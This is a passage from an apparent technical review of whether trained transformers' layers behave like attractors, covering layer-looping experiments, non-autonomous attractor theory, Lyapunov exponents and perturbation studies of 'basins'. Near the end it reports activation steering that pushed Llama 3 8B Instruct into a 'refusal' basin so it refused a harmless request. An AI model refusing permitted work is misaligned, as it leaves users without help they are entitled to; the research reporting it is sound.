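Replacing a layer's neighbours with copies of that layer removes the neighbours' contributions and also adds repeated ones. Leaving the neighbours out altogether did less harm than replacing them, so the repeated additions must have done damage of their own.

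Sun and colleagues also examined the states when the replacement started at layer 13. When they skipped the layers, the pattern of cosine similarity between depths resembled the full model's. When they repeated the centre layer, layer 16, the states drifted away from each other, and their variance changed sharply in the last two layers. If layer 16 had a strongly attracting fixed point near the states it normally receives, repeating it should have kept the states nearby and changed them less and less. An attracting fixed point farther away is still possible, since the first few steps towards it would also look like drift. But it would have little to do with the model's normal operation, because the later layers could not use the states on the way there.

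In a related experiment in the same paper, Sun and colleagues fed one state to all the middle layers in parallel, averaged the outputs and fed the average back in. Three rounds of this did better than one and were among the least harmful of the rearrangements. The best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers averaged.

Simple arithmetic would produce this proportion. Averaging $M$ layers gives $x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_l f_l(x)$, so each round adds only $1/M$ of their combined update, and it takes about $M$ rounds to add as much as the layers normally do. In this limited sense, one repeated map can roughly replace several different ones. But the existence of a best number of rounds counts against convergence to a useful fixed point, because additional rounds would have done no harm if the state had been approaching one.

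### Repeating blocks in newer models

Later experiments mostly kept every layer and ran a block of neighbouring layers more than once, which preserves the other layers' contributions. If $g$ is the block's map, plain repetition computes $g(g(x))$ and so on, then passes the result to the rest of the model.

Several extra passes usually make the model worse. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, tested three passes in Gemma 2 2B with every choice of first and last layer. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, every choice scored below the unmodified model's 68.75%, and some scored close to chance. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the average score over 16 benchmarks fell steadily with each additional pass, and after six passes it was 17.71 points lower, at 37.89%.

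Both groups could prevent the collapse by keeping the state close to where it would normally be. Lys and colleagues averaged the state with those from earlier passes. With the best block, layers 10 to 13, this gave 69.53% on WinoGrande, within the error of about 1.3 points on each score. Chen and colleagues took $K$ smaller steps,

$$x_{k+1} = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)x_k + \tfrac{1}{K}\,g(x_k),$$

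and combined the result with that of one ordinary pass. The biggest improvement they highlight is 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

The damped rule has the same fixed points as $g$, but it does not always get closer to them than an ordinary pass does. If $g$ halves the distance to a fixed point, one ordinary pass leaves 50% of that distance, while three damped steps leave $(1 - 0.5/3)^3$, or about 58%. The damped procedure ends farther from the fixed point in this simple case, so even if the fixed point gives a better answer, convergence cannot explain the gains. Chen and colleagues also tried methods designed to speed up convergence, such as Anderson acceleration, but none reliably did better. They conclude from benchmark scores that the looped middle of a pretrained model is "not contractive in any useful sense", though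 these scores do not directly measure whether states get closer together.

A single extra pass through a well-chosen block of layers sometimes helps without any damping. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, ran each contiguous block of Qwen3-8B twice and tested the result on part of MMLU-Pro. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy, while repeating blocks that included layers from both sides of layer 6 made it collapse. Applying the model's output step at different depths gives next-token distributions that also change abruptly at layer 6. Repetition seems to work only when a block's output resembles its usual input. This condition is much weaker than a fixed point, since a state can keep changing while staying within the range that a layer handles well.

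The gains from an extra pass are often too small to distinguish from chance. Sukthanker and Cameron chose a block of Qwen3-8B using text separate from the benchmarks and repeated it without training. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on the grade-school arithmetic problems of GSM8K ($p = 0.06$) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on the harder problems of MATH-500 ($p = 0.74$).

The blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy II* reports clearer improvements for Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model. Running layer 33 twice and every other layer once raised its score by 0.0945 on 139 scenarios about emotions and by 0.0179 on 120 arithmetic questions. But the post selects its four best configurations out of 397 using the same questions it reports results on, which probably inflates the improvements.

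Sources disagree about how much the block's boundaries matter. *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports that moving a useful block by a single layer removes the benefit or does harm, which suggests that the block works as a unit. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, four overlapping blocks (layer 33 alone, layers 31 to 33, layers 30 to 34 and layers 26 to 33) all helped by similar amounts.

Accuracy rises much more when the repeated block can differ for each question. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for a separate sequence of layers for each question. When the search could only repeat layers, Llama 3 8B Instruct went from 69.0% to 87.2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. However, the search used the correct answer to decide which sequences to keep, and each question has only a few options, so trying enough sequences will sometimes produce the right answer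 by chance. Searching over ways to skip layers gave 93.2%.

Westerhoff and colleagues examined sequences, found in a similar search, that corrected a wrong answer by skipping some layers and repeating others. Undoing one skip or repeat usually brought the error back. If the repeated layers had worked by moving the state to a stable fixed point, the corrections should have survived more often.

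## Attraction and stability over a finite number of layers

The trajectories of a changing rule can approach each other even when the rule has no resting point, as in the alternating example. The non-autonomous theory of attraction starts from this fact.

### Forward and pullback attraction

Zelik's *Attractors. Then and Now* (2022) defines the global attractor of an autonomous system as a compact set (in finite dimensions, closed and bounded) that the system maps onto itself and that attracts every bounded set of starting states as time goes to infinity.

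Now let the rule change, $x_{t+1} = H_t(x_t)$, with $t$ running over all the integers, and write $\varphi(t, \tau, x)$ for the state at time $t$ of the trajectory that starts from $x$ at time $\tau$. Because the rule changes, the attractor generally has to move too. It becomes a family of compact sets $A(t)$, one for each time, with $H_t(A(t)) = A(t+1)$. The family is a forward attractor if, for every starting time $\tau$ and every bounded set $B$ of starting states,

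$$\mathrm{dist}\big(\varphi(t, \tau, B),\, A(t)\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

and a pullback attractor if, for every time $t$ and every such $B$,

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(\varphi(t, \tau, B),\, A(t)\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } \tau \to -\infty.$$

Here dist is the greatest distance from a point of the first set to the second set. Forward attraction describes where a system will be if it keeps running, while pullback attraction describes where it is now if it has already been running for a very long time.

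In an autonomous system, pullback and forward attraction are equivalent because only the elapsed time matters. When the rule changes over time, a system can have a pullback attractor but no forward attractor. Suppose the rule halves the state at every step before time 0 and doubles it at every step from then on. Zero is the pullback attractor because, for any given time, a trajectory that started early enough is close to zero by then. But from time 0 onward every nonzero state moves away from zero, so there is no forward attractor.

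If the rule doubles the state at each step before time 0 and halves it at each step afterward, every trajectory approaches zero in the future, but starting earlier from the same nonzero state makes the present state larger. The system therefore has no pullback attractor. It has many forward attractors, because for any number $c$, the trajectory $x_t = c\,2^{-|t|}$ obeys the rule and all other trajectories approach it. *Numerical Dynamics of Integrodifference Equations* notes that forward attractors need not be unique and that systems with the same pullback attractor can have entirely different futures.

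The trajectories $c\,2^{-|t|}$ are examples of bounded entire solutions, which follow the changing rule at every past and future step and stay within a bounded region. When a pullback attractor exists, it consists of exactly the states that lie on such solutions.

### When one trajectory attracts all the others

Huynh and Kalkan give conditions under which there is only one bounded entire solution and it attracts everything in both senses. Let $\lambda_t$ be a Lipschitz constant of $H_t$, meaning that the map never multiplies the distance between two states by more than $\lambda_t$. The main condition is that for some window length $T$ and some number $\ell < 1$,

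$$\lambda_\tau\, \lambda_{\tau+1} \cdots \lambda_{\tau+T-1} \le \ell \quad \text{for every } \tau.$$

A sequence of maps can contract distances overall even if some of the individual maps expand them. If the Lipschitz constants alternate between 2 and 0.25, their product over any two consecutive steps is 0.5, so distances at least halve every two steps.

The rule must also send at least one bounded sequence of states to a bounded sequence, and the distance a given state travels in $T$ steps must have an upper limit that does not depend on the starting time. A boundedness condition like this is necessary because trajectories can approach each other without staying bounded. Under the rule $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + t$, for example, they all approach $2t - 4$, which grows without bound.

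Under these conditions, the gap between any two trajectories shrinks by at least the factor $\ell$ in every window. After $k$ windows, a trajectory that started from $u$ is within

$$\frac{\ell^k}{1-\ell}\, D(u)$$

of the special solution, where $D(u)$ is the greatest distance that $u$ can travel in one window. With $\ell = 0.5$, ten windows bring this down to 0.2% of $D(u)$. So what was a fixed point for a fixed rule has become a fixed trajectory for a changing one. In the alternating example it is the alternation between $-2/3$ and $+2/3$.

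This kind of attraction is useful for recurrent networks that receive a stream of inputs. Take a one-number network, $h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + u_t$, with bounded inputs $u_t$. Its bounded entire solution is

$$h_t = u_{t-1} + 0.5\,u_{t-2} + 0.25\,u_{t-3} + \dots$$

A network has the echo state property when its present state depends on the history of inputs, mostly the recent ones, and no longer on the state it started in. In terms of pullback attraction, the present state converges to a single value as one starts the network earlier and earlier with the same input history.

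A transformer has no such stream of inputs during a forward pass. The prompt enters only once, as the initial state. If the layers contracted distances strongly enough for all trajectories to merge, all prompts of the same length would therefore produce practically the same output. Useful attraction has to be partial, so that some differences between states can disappear but those that matter for the next token remain.

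### Adding layers that do not exist

Both definitions need infinitely many steps. One can supply the missing steps by imagining layers before the first and after the last, but the choice of imagined layers determines the attractor.

Pick any state $p$ and put infinitely many layers before layer 0, each of which moves the state halfway towards $p$:

$$H_t(x) = 0.5x + 0.5p \quad \text{for } t < 0.$$

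A trajectory that started long ago is very close to $p$ when it reaches layer 0. The real layers then carry it along the forward pass that starts from $p$. Since the layers are continuous functions, this forward pass is the pullback attractor at every real layer, even if all the real layers drive neighbouring states apart. The point $p$ was arbitrary and could be the initial state of any prompt, so every forward pass of every transformer is the pullback attractor for some choice of imaginary layers. If the imaginary layers instead leave every state unchanged, there is no pullback attractor, because no compact set can contain all the states that reach layer 0.

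Forward attraction also depends on what we add after the last layer. If every added layer moves the state halfway towards some $q$, all trajectories converge to $q$, and each of them is a forward attractor. If every added layer doubles the state, different final states move apart without limit, and there is no forward attractor. The model never repeats its last layer forever either, although that might look like a more natural way to extend it.

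The same problem arises in other fields. Oceanographers, for instance, may have measured a current for only a few weeks. Karrasch (2012), in *Linearization of Hyperbolic Finite-Time Processes*, describes earlier work that extended such a system to all times and then applied the infinite-time theory, with results that depended on an extension that was not unique. Karrasch instead treats the system as "unextendible" and uses only what happens within the available time. The framework allows any compact set of times, including a finite list, so the layers of a transformer qualify. (Karrasch assumes that every map is invertible, which a trained layer need not be.)

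### Stability becomes a matter of rates

A fixed point is usually called stable if states that start within $\delta$ of it stay within $\varepsilon$ of it. The same definition applies to a trajectory, where it is called Lyapunov stability. It is much less informative over a finite time because, as Karrasch points out, it then holds under very general assumptions.

Suppose each of 32 layers doubles all distances, so that a small difference grows by a factor of $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. Choosing $\delta$ to be $2^{32}$ times smaller than $\varepsilon$ still satisfies the definition of Lyapunov stability. If the doubling continued over infinitely many steps, no single $\delta$ would work, and the definition would exclude the system. A transformer has finitely many layers, so its forward pass is Lyapunov stable whenever those layers are continuous, and calling it stable adds no further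 information.

What differs between one network and another is the rate. If $r_l$ is the size of a difference between two trajectories as they enter layer $l$, its average logarithmic growth rate between layers $k$ and $l$ is

$$\frac{\ln r_l - \ln r_k}{l - k}.$$

Karrasch calls a trajectory finite-time attractive if every small difference from it shrinks between every pair of times, as computed from the Jacobians along the trajectory. For a stack of invertible layers and Euclidean distance, this means that the largest singular value of every layer's Jacobian is below 1, so each Jacobian shortens every nonzero vector. When there are finitely many time steps, Karrasch's results then guarantee that all states starting close enough to the trajectory move closer to it at every step.

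Even when every layer shrinks the difference between two states, the whole stack may not shrink it much. If each layer multiplies the difference by 0.9, about 3% of it is left after 32 layers, but if the factor is 0.99, about 72% is left. Both cases count as attracting in the infinite-time theory, because the difference would shrink to zero over infinitely many layers. Whether the remaining 3% matters depends on how sensitive the output is to it.

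### Rates depend on how one measures distance

Consider a layer that acts on two numbers by the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so applying $A$ repeatedly moves every state toward zero. But applying it once sends $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0.5)$, which is about twice as long. The largest singular value is about 2.12, so $A$ is not attractive in Euclidean distance.

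If we divide the first coordinate by 10 before computing the length, the entry 2 becomes 0.2 and the largest singular value falls to about 0.61. Measured this way, the same matrix shrinks every difference by at least 39%. A process is hyperbolic, in the sense used here, if it separates into shrinking and growing directions. Karrasch notes that a process can be hyperbolic under one norm (measure of length) and not under another.

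The choice of norm doesn't affect the rate over infinitely many steps, because any two norms on a finite-dimensional space differ by at most a constant factor, and that factor's contribution to the average shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. With 32 layers, the choice can determine whether a difference is counted as growing or shrinking. Suppose a norm gives some directions ten times as much weight as the others. If a difference shrinks to 72% of its Euclidean length but turns from a low-weight direction to a high-weight one, its size in that norm can be 7.2 times what it was originally.

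This is a practical problem for transformers, because the gains make Euclidean distance an imperfect guide to how the next sublayers will respond. One could choose a norm that reflects what the later layers respond to, but one must fix it before looking at the rates. If one can choose a new norm at every layer to suit the result, then by the relabelling argument any invertible stack can be made to contract.

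### Stable layers can make an unstable stack

Let a second layer act by

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are also both 0.5, so either layer, repeated alone, has a fixed point at zero that attracts every state. Applying $A$ and then $B$ gives

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose larger eigenvalue is about 4.49. Starting from $(0, 1)$, the state goes to $(2, 0.5)$, then $(1, 4.25)$, then $(9, 2.125)$, then about $(4.5, 19.1)$. Layer $A$ doubles the second coordinate and adds it to the first, and layer $B$ doubles the first and adds it to the second. Repeating $A$ would have done no lasting harm, because nothing in $A$ feeds the first coordinate back into the second. Sixteen such pairs, or 32 layers, multiply the leading direction by about 27 billion.

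Conversely, two layers that each expand one direction can together contract every direction. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and divides the second by 10, and the next divides the first by 10 and doubles the second, both coordinates end up at a fifth of their original size.

The eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian therefore do not show whether the stack is stable. Singular values are safer, because the product of the layers' largest singular values is an upper limit on how much the whole stack can stretch a small difference. But the limit may be far too high, as in the second example, where it is 4 and the true factor is 0.2. The condition of Huynh and Kalkan has the same weakness. It multiplies the worst cases of the individual maps, even if no single difference meets all of them, so a system that fails the condition may still contract.

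### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

One can avoid this by multiplying the Jacobians first and measuring the stretching afterwards. Let $J_l$ be the Jacobian of layer $l$ at the state it receives. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent of the stack is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{L} \ln \sigma_{\max}\big(J_{L-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\big),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. It is the average logarithmic growth per layer of the small difference that the stack stretches most. A value of 0.1 over 32 layers means growth by a factor of $e^{3.2}$, or about 25.

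The exponent depends on the starting state and the norm. It compares only the two ends of the stack, so it can be negative even when there is large growth in between. A negative exponent is therefore a weaker property than finite-time attraction. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) note that the result can also change considerably with the set of initial displacements followed, especially over short times. They treat all directions equally, as is usual.

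Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, computed these exponents for trained classifiers. Their networks were fully connected, an older and simpler design than the transformer, with no attention or skip connections. The first task was to classify points in the plane as inside or outside a circle. After training on 36,000 points, the networks were at least 98% accurate.

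When Storm and colleagues plotted the exponent for every point in the plane, they found ridges of large positive values along the boundary between the two classes, where a small step across the boundary changed the output a great deal. The ridges were sharpest in deep networks with few neurons per layer. As depth increased, the total stretching on a ridge, $L\Lambda$, levelled off. Storm and colleagues argue that this happens because the task only requires the network to stretch the typical gap between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary into a difference of about 1 in the output.

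Storm and colleagues found a similar pattern for handwritten digits, using a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons that reached 98.88% accuracy. Inputs near the centre of a digit's cluster had very small or negative exponents, and inputs between clusters had much larger ones. The network made more errors on test images with large exponents, and predictions for these images were less certain across networks trained from different starting weights. When they altered an image of a 9 step by step until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the boundary and fell again on the other side.

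They describe the two sides of a ridge as basins of attraction. The term is better justified here than for a basin defined only by its output, because a negative exponent shows that small differences inside the region shrink. A useful network needs this kind of partial attraction, in which differences within a class die out and differences between classes grow. Still, the pattern only describes where trajectories end up relative to each other after $L$ layers, and there is no state that they would keep approaching if the network continued.

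This may not carry over well to transformers. Storm and colleagues found that the ridges gradually disappeared as the layers got wider. A wide enough network can separate the classes just by spreading the inputs out in many dimensions, so its hidden weights can be random and only its output weights need training. Transformers are very wide compared with their depth. Pythia-410M has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token, whereas the digit network had 16 layers of 20 neurons each.

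Kuehn and Wöhrer found the same kind of ridge in continuous-depth models, which replace the layers with a differential equation, again on two-dimensional classification tasks. They also added a training penalty for exponents far from zero early in the motion, which lowered the ridge and made the model harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. This is some evidence that the exponents capture a property that affects the model's behaviour.

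### Stretching in Pythia during training

Farid measured the exponents in two transformers trained on language, using eleven checkpoints of the 6-layer Pythia-70M, from initialization to step 143,000, and six checkpoints of the 12-layer Pythia-160M. Farid treated each layer as a map on the full state of a 16-token text, as the argument about the state of the system requires, and averaged the results over eight prompts.

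The vectors in the residual stream grow with depth, and this growth alone would make differences larger. Farid therefore reports a relative exponent for each layer,

$$\tilde\Lambda_l = \ln \sigma_l - \ln \frac{|x_{l+1}|}{|x_l|},$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the largest singular value of the layer's Jacobian. It is positive when the layer stretches some small difference more than it lengthens the state. For the stack as a whole, Farid reports $\Lambda$ without this correction, and a coherence

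$$\kappa = \frac{\ln \sigma_{\max}(J_{L-1} \cdots J_0)}{\ln \sigma_0 + \dots + \ln \sigma_{L-1}}.$$

A coherence of 1 means that each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, as with $A$ and $B$ above. Lower values mean weaker alignment.

| | Pythia-70M, start | Pythia-70M, end | Pythia-160M, start | Pythia-160M, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent of a layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
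| Exponent of the whole stack, $\Lambda$ | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence, $\kappa$ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Before training, a typical layer of Pythia-70M stretched its most sensitive direction about twice as much as it lengthened the state. By the end of training it stretched that direction about ten times as much, and the ratio was still rising. The last layer's relative exponent first dropped, from 0.53 to 0.22 by step 128, and all the layers became more expansive only later. The exponent of the whole stack changed much less, and in Pythia-70M it had settled by step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training. Individual layers became more sensitive while their sensitive directions became less aligned.

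Over the whole stack, the per-layer exponent is about 1.1 in the smaller model and 0.58 in Pythia-160M, but Pythia-160M has twice as many layers, so the total stretching is similar, a factor of about 750 in the smaller model and 1,050 in the larger. This resembles the levelling off that Storm and colleagues saw as they added layers. However, the totals were already similar before training, at about 185 and 220, so the resemblance need not come from what the models learned.

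Much of this stretching reflects the growth of the vectors, and Farid's averages allow a rough estimate of how much. Dividing $L\Lambda$ by $\kappa$ gives the sum of the $\ln \sigma_l$, and subtracting the relative exponents from this sum leaves the logarithm of the state's own lengthening. For the trained Pythia-70M this comes to

$$\frac{6 \times 1.1}{0.36} - 6 \times 2.32 \approx 4.4,$$

so the state became about 80 times longer on its way through the model. Relative to that length, the most stretched difference grew about ninefold. The same calculation for the untrained model gives about sevenfold. Thus training barely changed the relative stretching of the stack, although it made the individual layers far more expansive. (A few very large coordinates can dominate the length of the state, so dividing by it may hide growth in the others.)

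These results rule out the simplest kind of attraction, finite-time attraction in Euclidean distance, in both models. It requires every $\sigma_l$ to be below 1, and in the trained Pythia-70M their geometric mean was about 21. The theorem of Huynh and Kalkan also cannot apply to a system in which one window is the whole stack, because the product of the Lipschitz constants is at least as large as the total stretching.

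These results do not rule out attraction in some directions. Farid's method finds only the most stretched direction, and a 16-token text in Pythia-70M has 8,192 directions. The state could be approaching its neighbours along most of them and moving away along a few, as happens near a saddle point. Both models are also very small by current standards, and Farid leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way.

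## Experiments that report attractor-like behaviour in trained transformers

Farid's results do not rule out attraction in some directions. Several groups have looked for signs of it by moving a trained model's state off its usual path or by mapping how later layers respond to many states. They often describe their findings as self-correction, basins or attractors.

### How a state can seem to return

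Let $x_l$ be the normal trajectory and $x_l + \delta_l$ a displaced one. Subtracting one layer update from the other gives

$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + \big[f_l(x_l + \delta_l) - f_l(x_l)\big].$$

If the layer adds the same vector to both states, the bracket is zero and the skip connection carries the displacement forward unchanged. For the displacement to shrink, the bracket has to point against it.

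A displaced state can seem to return even when later layers do not shrink the displacement. Suppose the displacement has length 10 and later layers add the same vector of length 200 to both states. The displacement still has length 10, but the two paths seem to merge in a plot of the whole trajectory. Cosine similarity between the states also rises, because the shared vector makes both of them longer. Comparing outputs can also mislead, because states that remain far apart can lead to the same token probabilities.

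A replay control would separate attraction from large common additions and from growth. It records the additions $f_l(x_l)$ of the normal run and adds the same vectors to the displaced state. The displacement then stays constant by construction, so any recovery in the replay cannot be attraction. Only the additional recovery in the real run is evidence of attraction. Ruling out a flat output also requires measuring $|\delta_l|$ at every layer, using the full state.

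Measures of convergence that don't involve displacing the state provide the weakest evidence for attractors. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports "angular attractors with self-correcting dynamics" in models that process images. It measures convergence by the cosine similarity between a token's vector at each layer and the same token's final vector, which rises along an S-shaped curve to nearly 1. But this similarity must equal 1 at the last layer in any model, because there the final vector is compared with itself. If a vector starts at zero and each of $L$ layers adds an independent random vector of the same length, the similarity after $l$ layers is about $\sqrt{l/L}$ in a high-dimensional space. It reaches 0.87 after three quarters of the layers, even though nothing attracts the state.

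### Moving the state of Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts displaced the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed a prompt. They first applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to last-token vectors from all depths of the model. They laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane of the first two components. Then they ran the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", replaced the model's state with one of the grid points at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31, and compared the resulting path with the undisturbed one.

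Displacing the state at layer 0 produced highly variable paths that often ended far from the undisturbed one, and displacing it at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. Recovery was best at layers 7, 15 and 23, where the displaced paths varied less and stayed closer to the undisturbed path. According to the abstract, however, the attractor-like dynamics are "in the lower layers", and according to the discussion, self-correction is most robust there. Of the five layers tested, only layer 7 is a lower layer that recovered well. Layer 0 recovered badly, and layer 23 is nearly three quarters of the way up the network.

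The design may explain part of this pattern. A grid point fixes only two coordinates, and Fernando and Guitchounts filled in the other 4,094 directions with the average over all texts and depths, so even the grid point nearest the normal state differs from it in almost every direction. Vectors grow with depth, so this average is much longer than a typical vector at layer 0. Since normalization makes each addition nearly independent of the stream's length, the early layers can barely change its direction. In the middle of the model, the average is closer to the normal length. At layer 31, hardly any sublayers remain in which the state could recover.

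The plots show how the displaced paths move over the next 12 sublayers, or six layers. The undisturbed state also moves over those layers, so an arrow pointing to its old position does not show that the displaced state is approaching the undisturbed state's current position. If only the last token was displaced, attention could also have copied information back from the other tokens, whose vectors were intact.

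The experiment shows that the middle layers of this model tolerate a very crude replacement better than the first and last layers do. Showing attraction would require the replay control and a second prompt. States displaced from one prompt's path should return to that path, not to the other prompt's. If displaced states from both prompts went to the same average path, the model would be losing information about the prompt.

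### Rotations of single coordinates

In the same paper, Fernando and Guitchounts followed each of the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream through its 64 recordings, two per layer. They plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change and added up how far the path turned. The mean was 10.74 full rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They say the paths resemble unstable periodic orbits.

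A periodic orbit is a path that returns to its starting state and then repeats, which requires a rule that also repeats. It is unstable if nearby paths move away from it. A path can turn without closing. In a plot with a value on the horizontal axis and its gradient on the vertical axis, the point is in the upper half and moves right while the value rises, then is in the lower half and moves left while the value falls. The path of any value that goes up and down therefore tends to circle clockwise.

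One can calculate how much turning to expect from pure chance. Let $s_l$ be what sublayer $l$ adds to the coordinate. If the gradient at each recording is half the difference between the next value and the previous one, a common choice, then each move in the plot is

$$\left(s_l,\ \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{l+1} - s_{l-1})\right).$$

When the additions are independent and follow the same normal distribution around zero, each move is turned clockwise from the previous one by an average of $\sqrt{2}/8$, or about 0.177, of a full rotation. The 64 recordings give 63 moves, with 62 turns between them, so the expected total is about 11 rotations.

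Attention and MLP sublayers alternate, and Fernando and Guitchounts found that attention changes the residual stream less. If one kind of sublayer made far smaller additions than the other, the same calculation would give about 8 rotations. The reported 10.74 is within this range, so a coordinate that receives random additions would make about as many rotations.

The shuffled control does not rule this out. If each value keeps its own gradient when the layers are shuffled, the average rotation over shuffles is zero for any data, because each order is as likely as its reverse and reversing the order reverses every turn. A better control would shuffle the attention additions and the MLP additions separately, then rebuild the path and recompute the gradients. Only rotation beyond that control would indicate some organization across layers, and it would be an orbit only if the path also closed.

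### Stable regions

Another group of experiments looks for regions of states that the later layers treat alike. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and replaced the last token's vector after the first layer with a mixture,

$$A + \alpha(B - A),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the vectors from the two prompts. They measured $d(\alpha)$, how far the last layer's output moved from its normal value for the first prompt, at 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

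As $\alpha$ increased, the output of Qwen2-0.5B for two prompts ending "the street was very" and "the street was in" barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For prompts ending "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first pair of states lies in different stable regions and the second pair in the same one. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training, while the output of untrained models changed almost linearly. Results were similar in several other model families but not in Gemma.

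These curves plot $d(\alpha)$ as a fraction of $d(1)$, so they don't show that differences shrink inside a region. Suppose the layers make the distance between $A$ and $B$ 100 times larger, and $d(0.2)$ is 1% of $d(1)$. The curve looks flat up to $\alpha = 0.2$, but $d(0.2)$ is equal to the whole original distance between $A$ and $B$. The displacement started at a fifth of that distance, so the layers have stretched it fivefold. The experiment does establish that the stretching is very uneven, much like the ridges that Storm and colleagues found in classifiers. Comparing $d(\alpha)$ with $\alpha|B - A|$, the size of the original displacement, would show whether there is contraction as well.

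Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the shape of these regions in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the last token's vector after an early layer without changing its length, and measured how far the residual stream had moved at the second-to-last layer. They again found plateaus, which are ranges of angles over which the later state hardly changed. A flat output step can't explain these plateaus, because the measurement was taken before that step.

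They wanted to know whether plateaus end sooner along directions that represent a concept. For gender, for instance, they took the average difference between states for sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then pushed states along mixtures of two such directions. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the parts of the push along each direction, each divided by the push that would end the plateau on its own, the edge of the plateau fits the curve

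$$u_1^p + u_2^p = 1.$$

A mixture of two directions needs the same rescaled push as either direction alone when $p = 2$, and a larger one when $p$ is higher. In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for 318 pairs of concept directions, compared with 2.02 for both random directions and differences between randomly chosen states.

The effect is consistent but small. At $p = 2.3$, an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a single direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as a sign that the model suppresses the interference that arises when it represents more concepts than the stream has dimensions. They acknowledge that plateaus might come from some other learned robustness. The exponent shows that some directions are special, but it doesn't show that the later layers reduce a displacement along any of them.

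### Natural and artificial states

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested whether plateaus also surround artificial states, assembled from feature directions that an auxiliary network had learned. It found none like those around real states, so the insensitivity of later layers depends on where a state lies.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped larger models in more detail. They drew a circle of equally long vectors through a state, sent it through one or more layers, and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. They call a region of the circle a basin if the output moves more slowly there than in the surrounding regions. On circles through two natural states, a ridge of fast movement separated two basins. Pairs of artificial states with the same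 mean and covariance as natural ones usually shared a single basin. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, the ridge was higher for a natural pair than for such an artificial pair 94% to 98% of the time.

Here too, a basin does not necessarily bring neighbouring states closer together. The input moves along the circle at speed $|x|$ per radian, so neighbouring states on the circle converge only where the output moves more slowly than this. A minimum in output speed between two high peaks may still be above $|x|$. Dividing the measured speed by $|x|$, in many directions around each state, would show whether neighbouring states converge.

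The changes in length are better evidence of correction. Natural vectors generally grew from layer to layer, but artificial ones became shorter at many layers, which requires the layers to add vectors that point partly against them. In thousands of dimensions, a random addition would be almost perpendicular to the state, so the layers seem to be removing something from the artificial states. What they remove could be a component that all the artificial states share, in which case each would shorten without getting closer to the others.

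After more layers, the artificial vectors grew at nearly the same rate as natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues take this to mean that the model moves the artificial vectors into more natural regions. But each layer also adds its own output, so the injected vector may have become a small part of the total. One could distinguish these explanations by injecting two artificial vectors into the same prompt and tracking the distance between them.

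The two explanations involve different behaviour inside a layer. Shinkle points out that attention alone could produce something like a plateau. Once one token's attention score is well below the others, its weight is practically zero, and lowering the score further has almost no effect. The head then adds nearly the same vector to both states, and the skip connection preserves the difference between them. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the correction mainly to the MLPs, based on their own observations and those in the post *Activation plateaus*. An MLP can saturate too, so telling the explanations apart requires checking whether the responsible component's response points against the displacement.

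Finlayson and colleagues also used the basins to control a model. To make Llama 3.1 8B continue in Chinese, they added a vector to English states at layer 16 and chose its strength separately for each state, so that the state landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens from web pages outside Wikipedia, 77.9% of top predictions were Chinese, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The basins therefore help to predict what the model will do, but a map of where the output is flat would be just as useful for this, whether or not states converge there.

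In another test, pushing only the first token of a reply into a "refusal" basin led Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse a harmless request. The later tokens also tended to fall in that basin. Because each new token depends on the refusal already begun, this persistence across tokens is not evidence that states stay in a basin from layer to layer.

### Basins defined by the output

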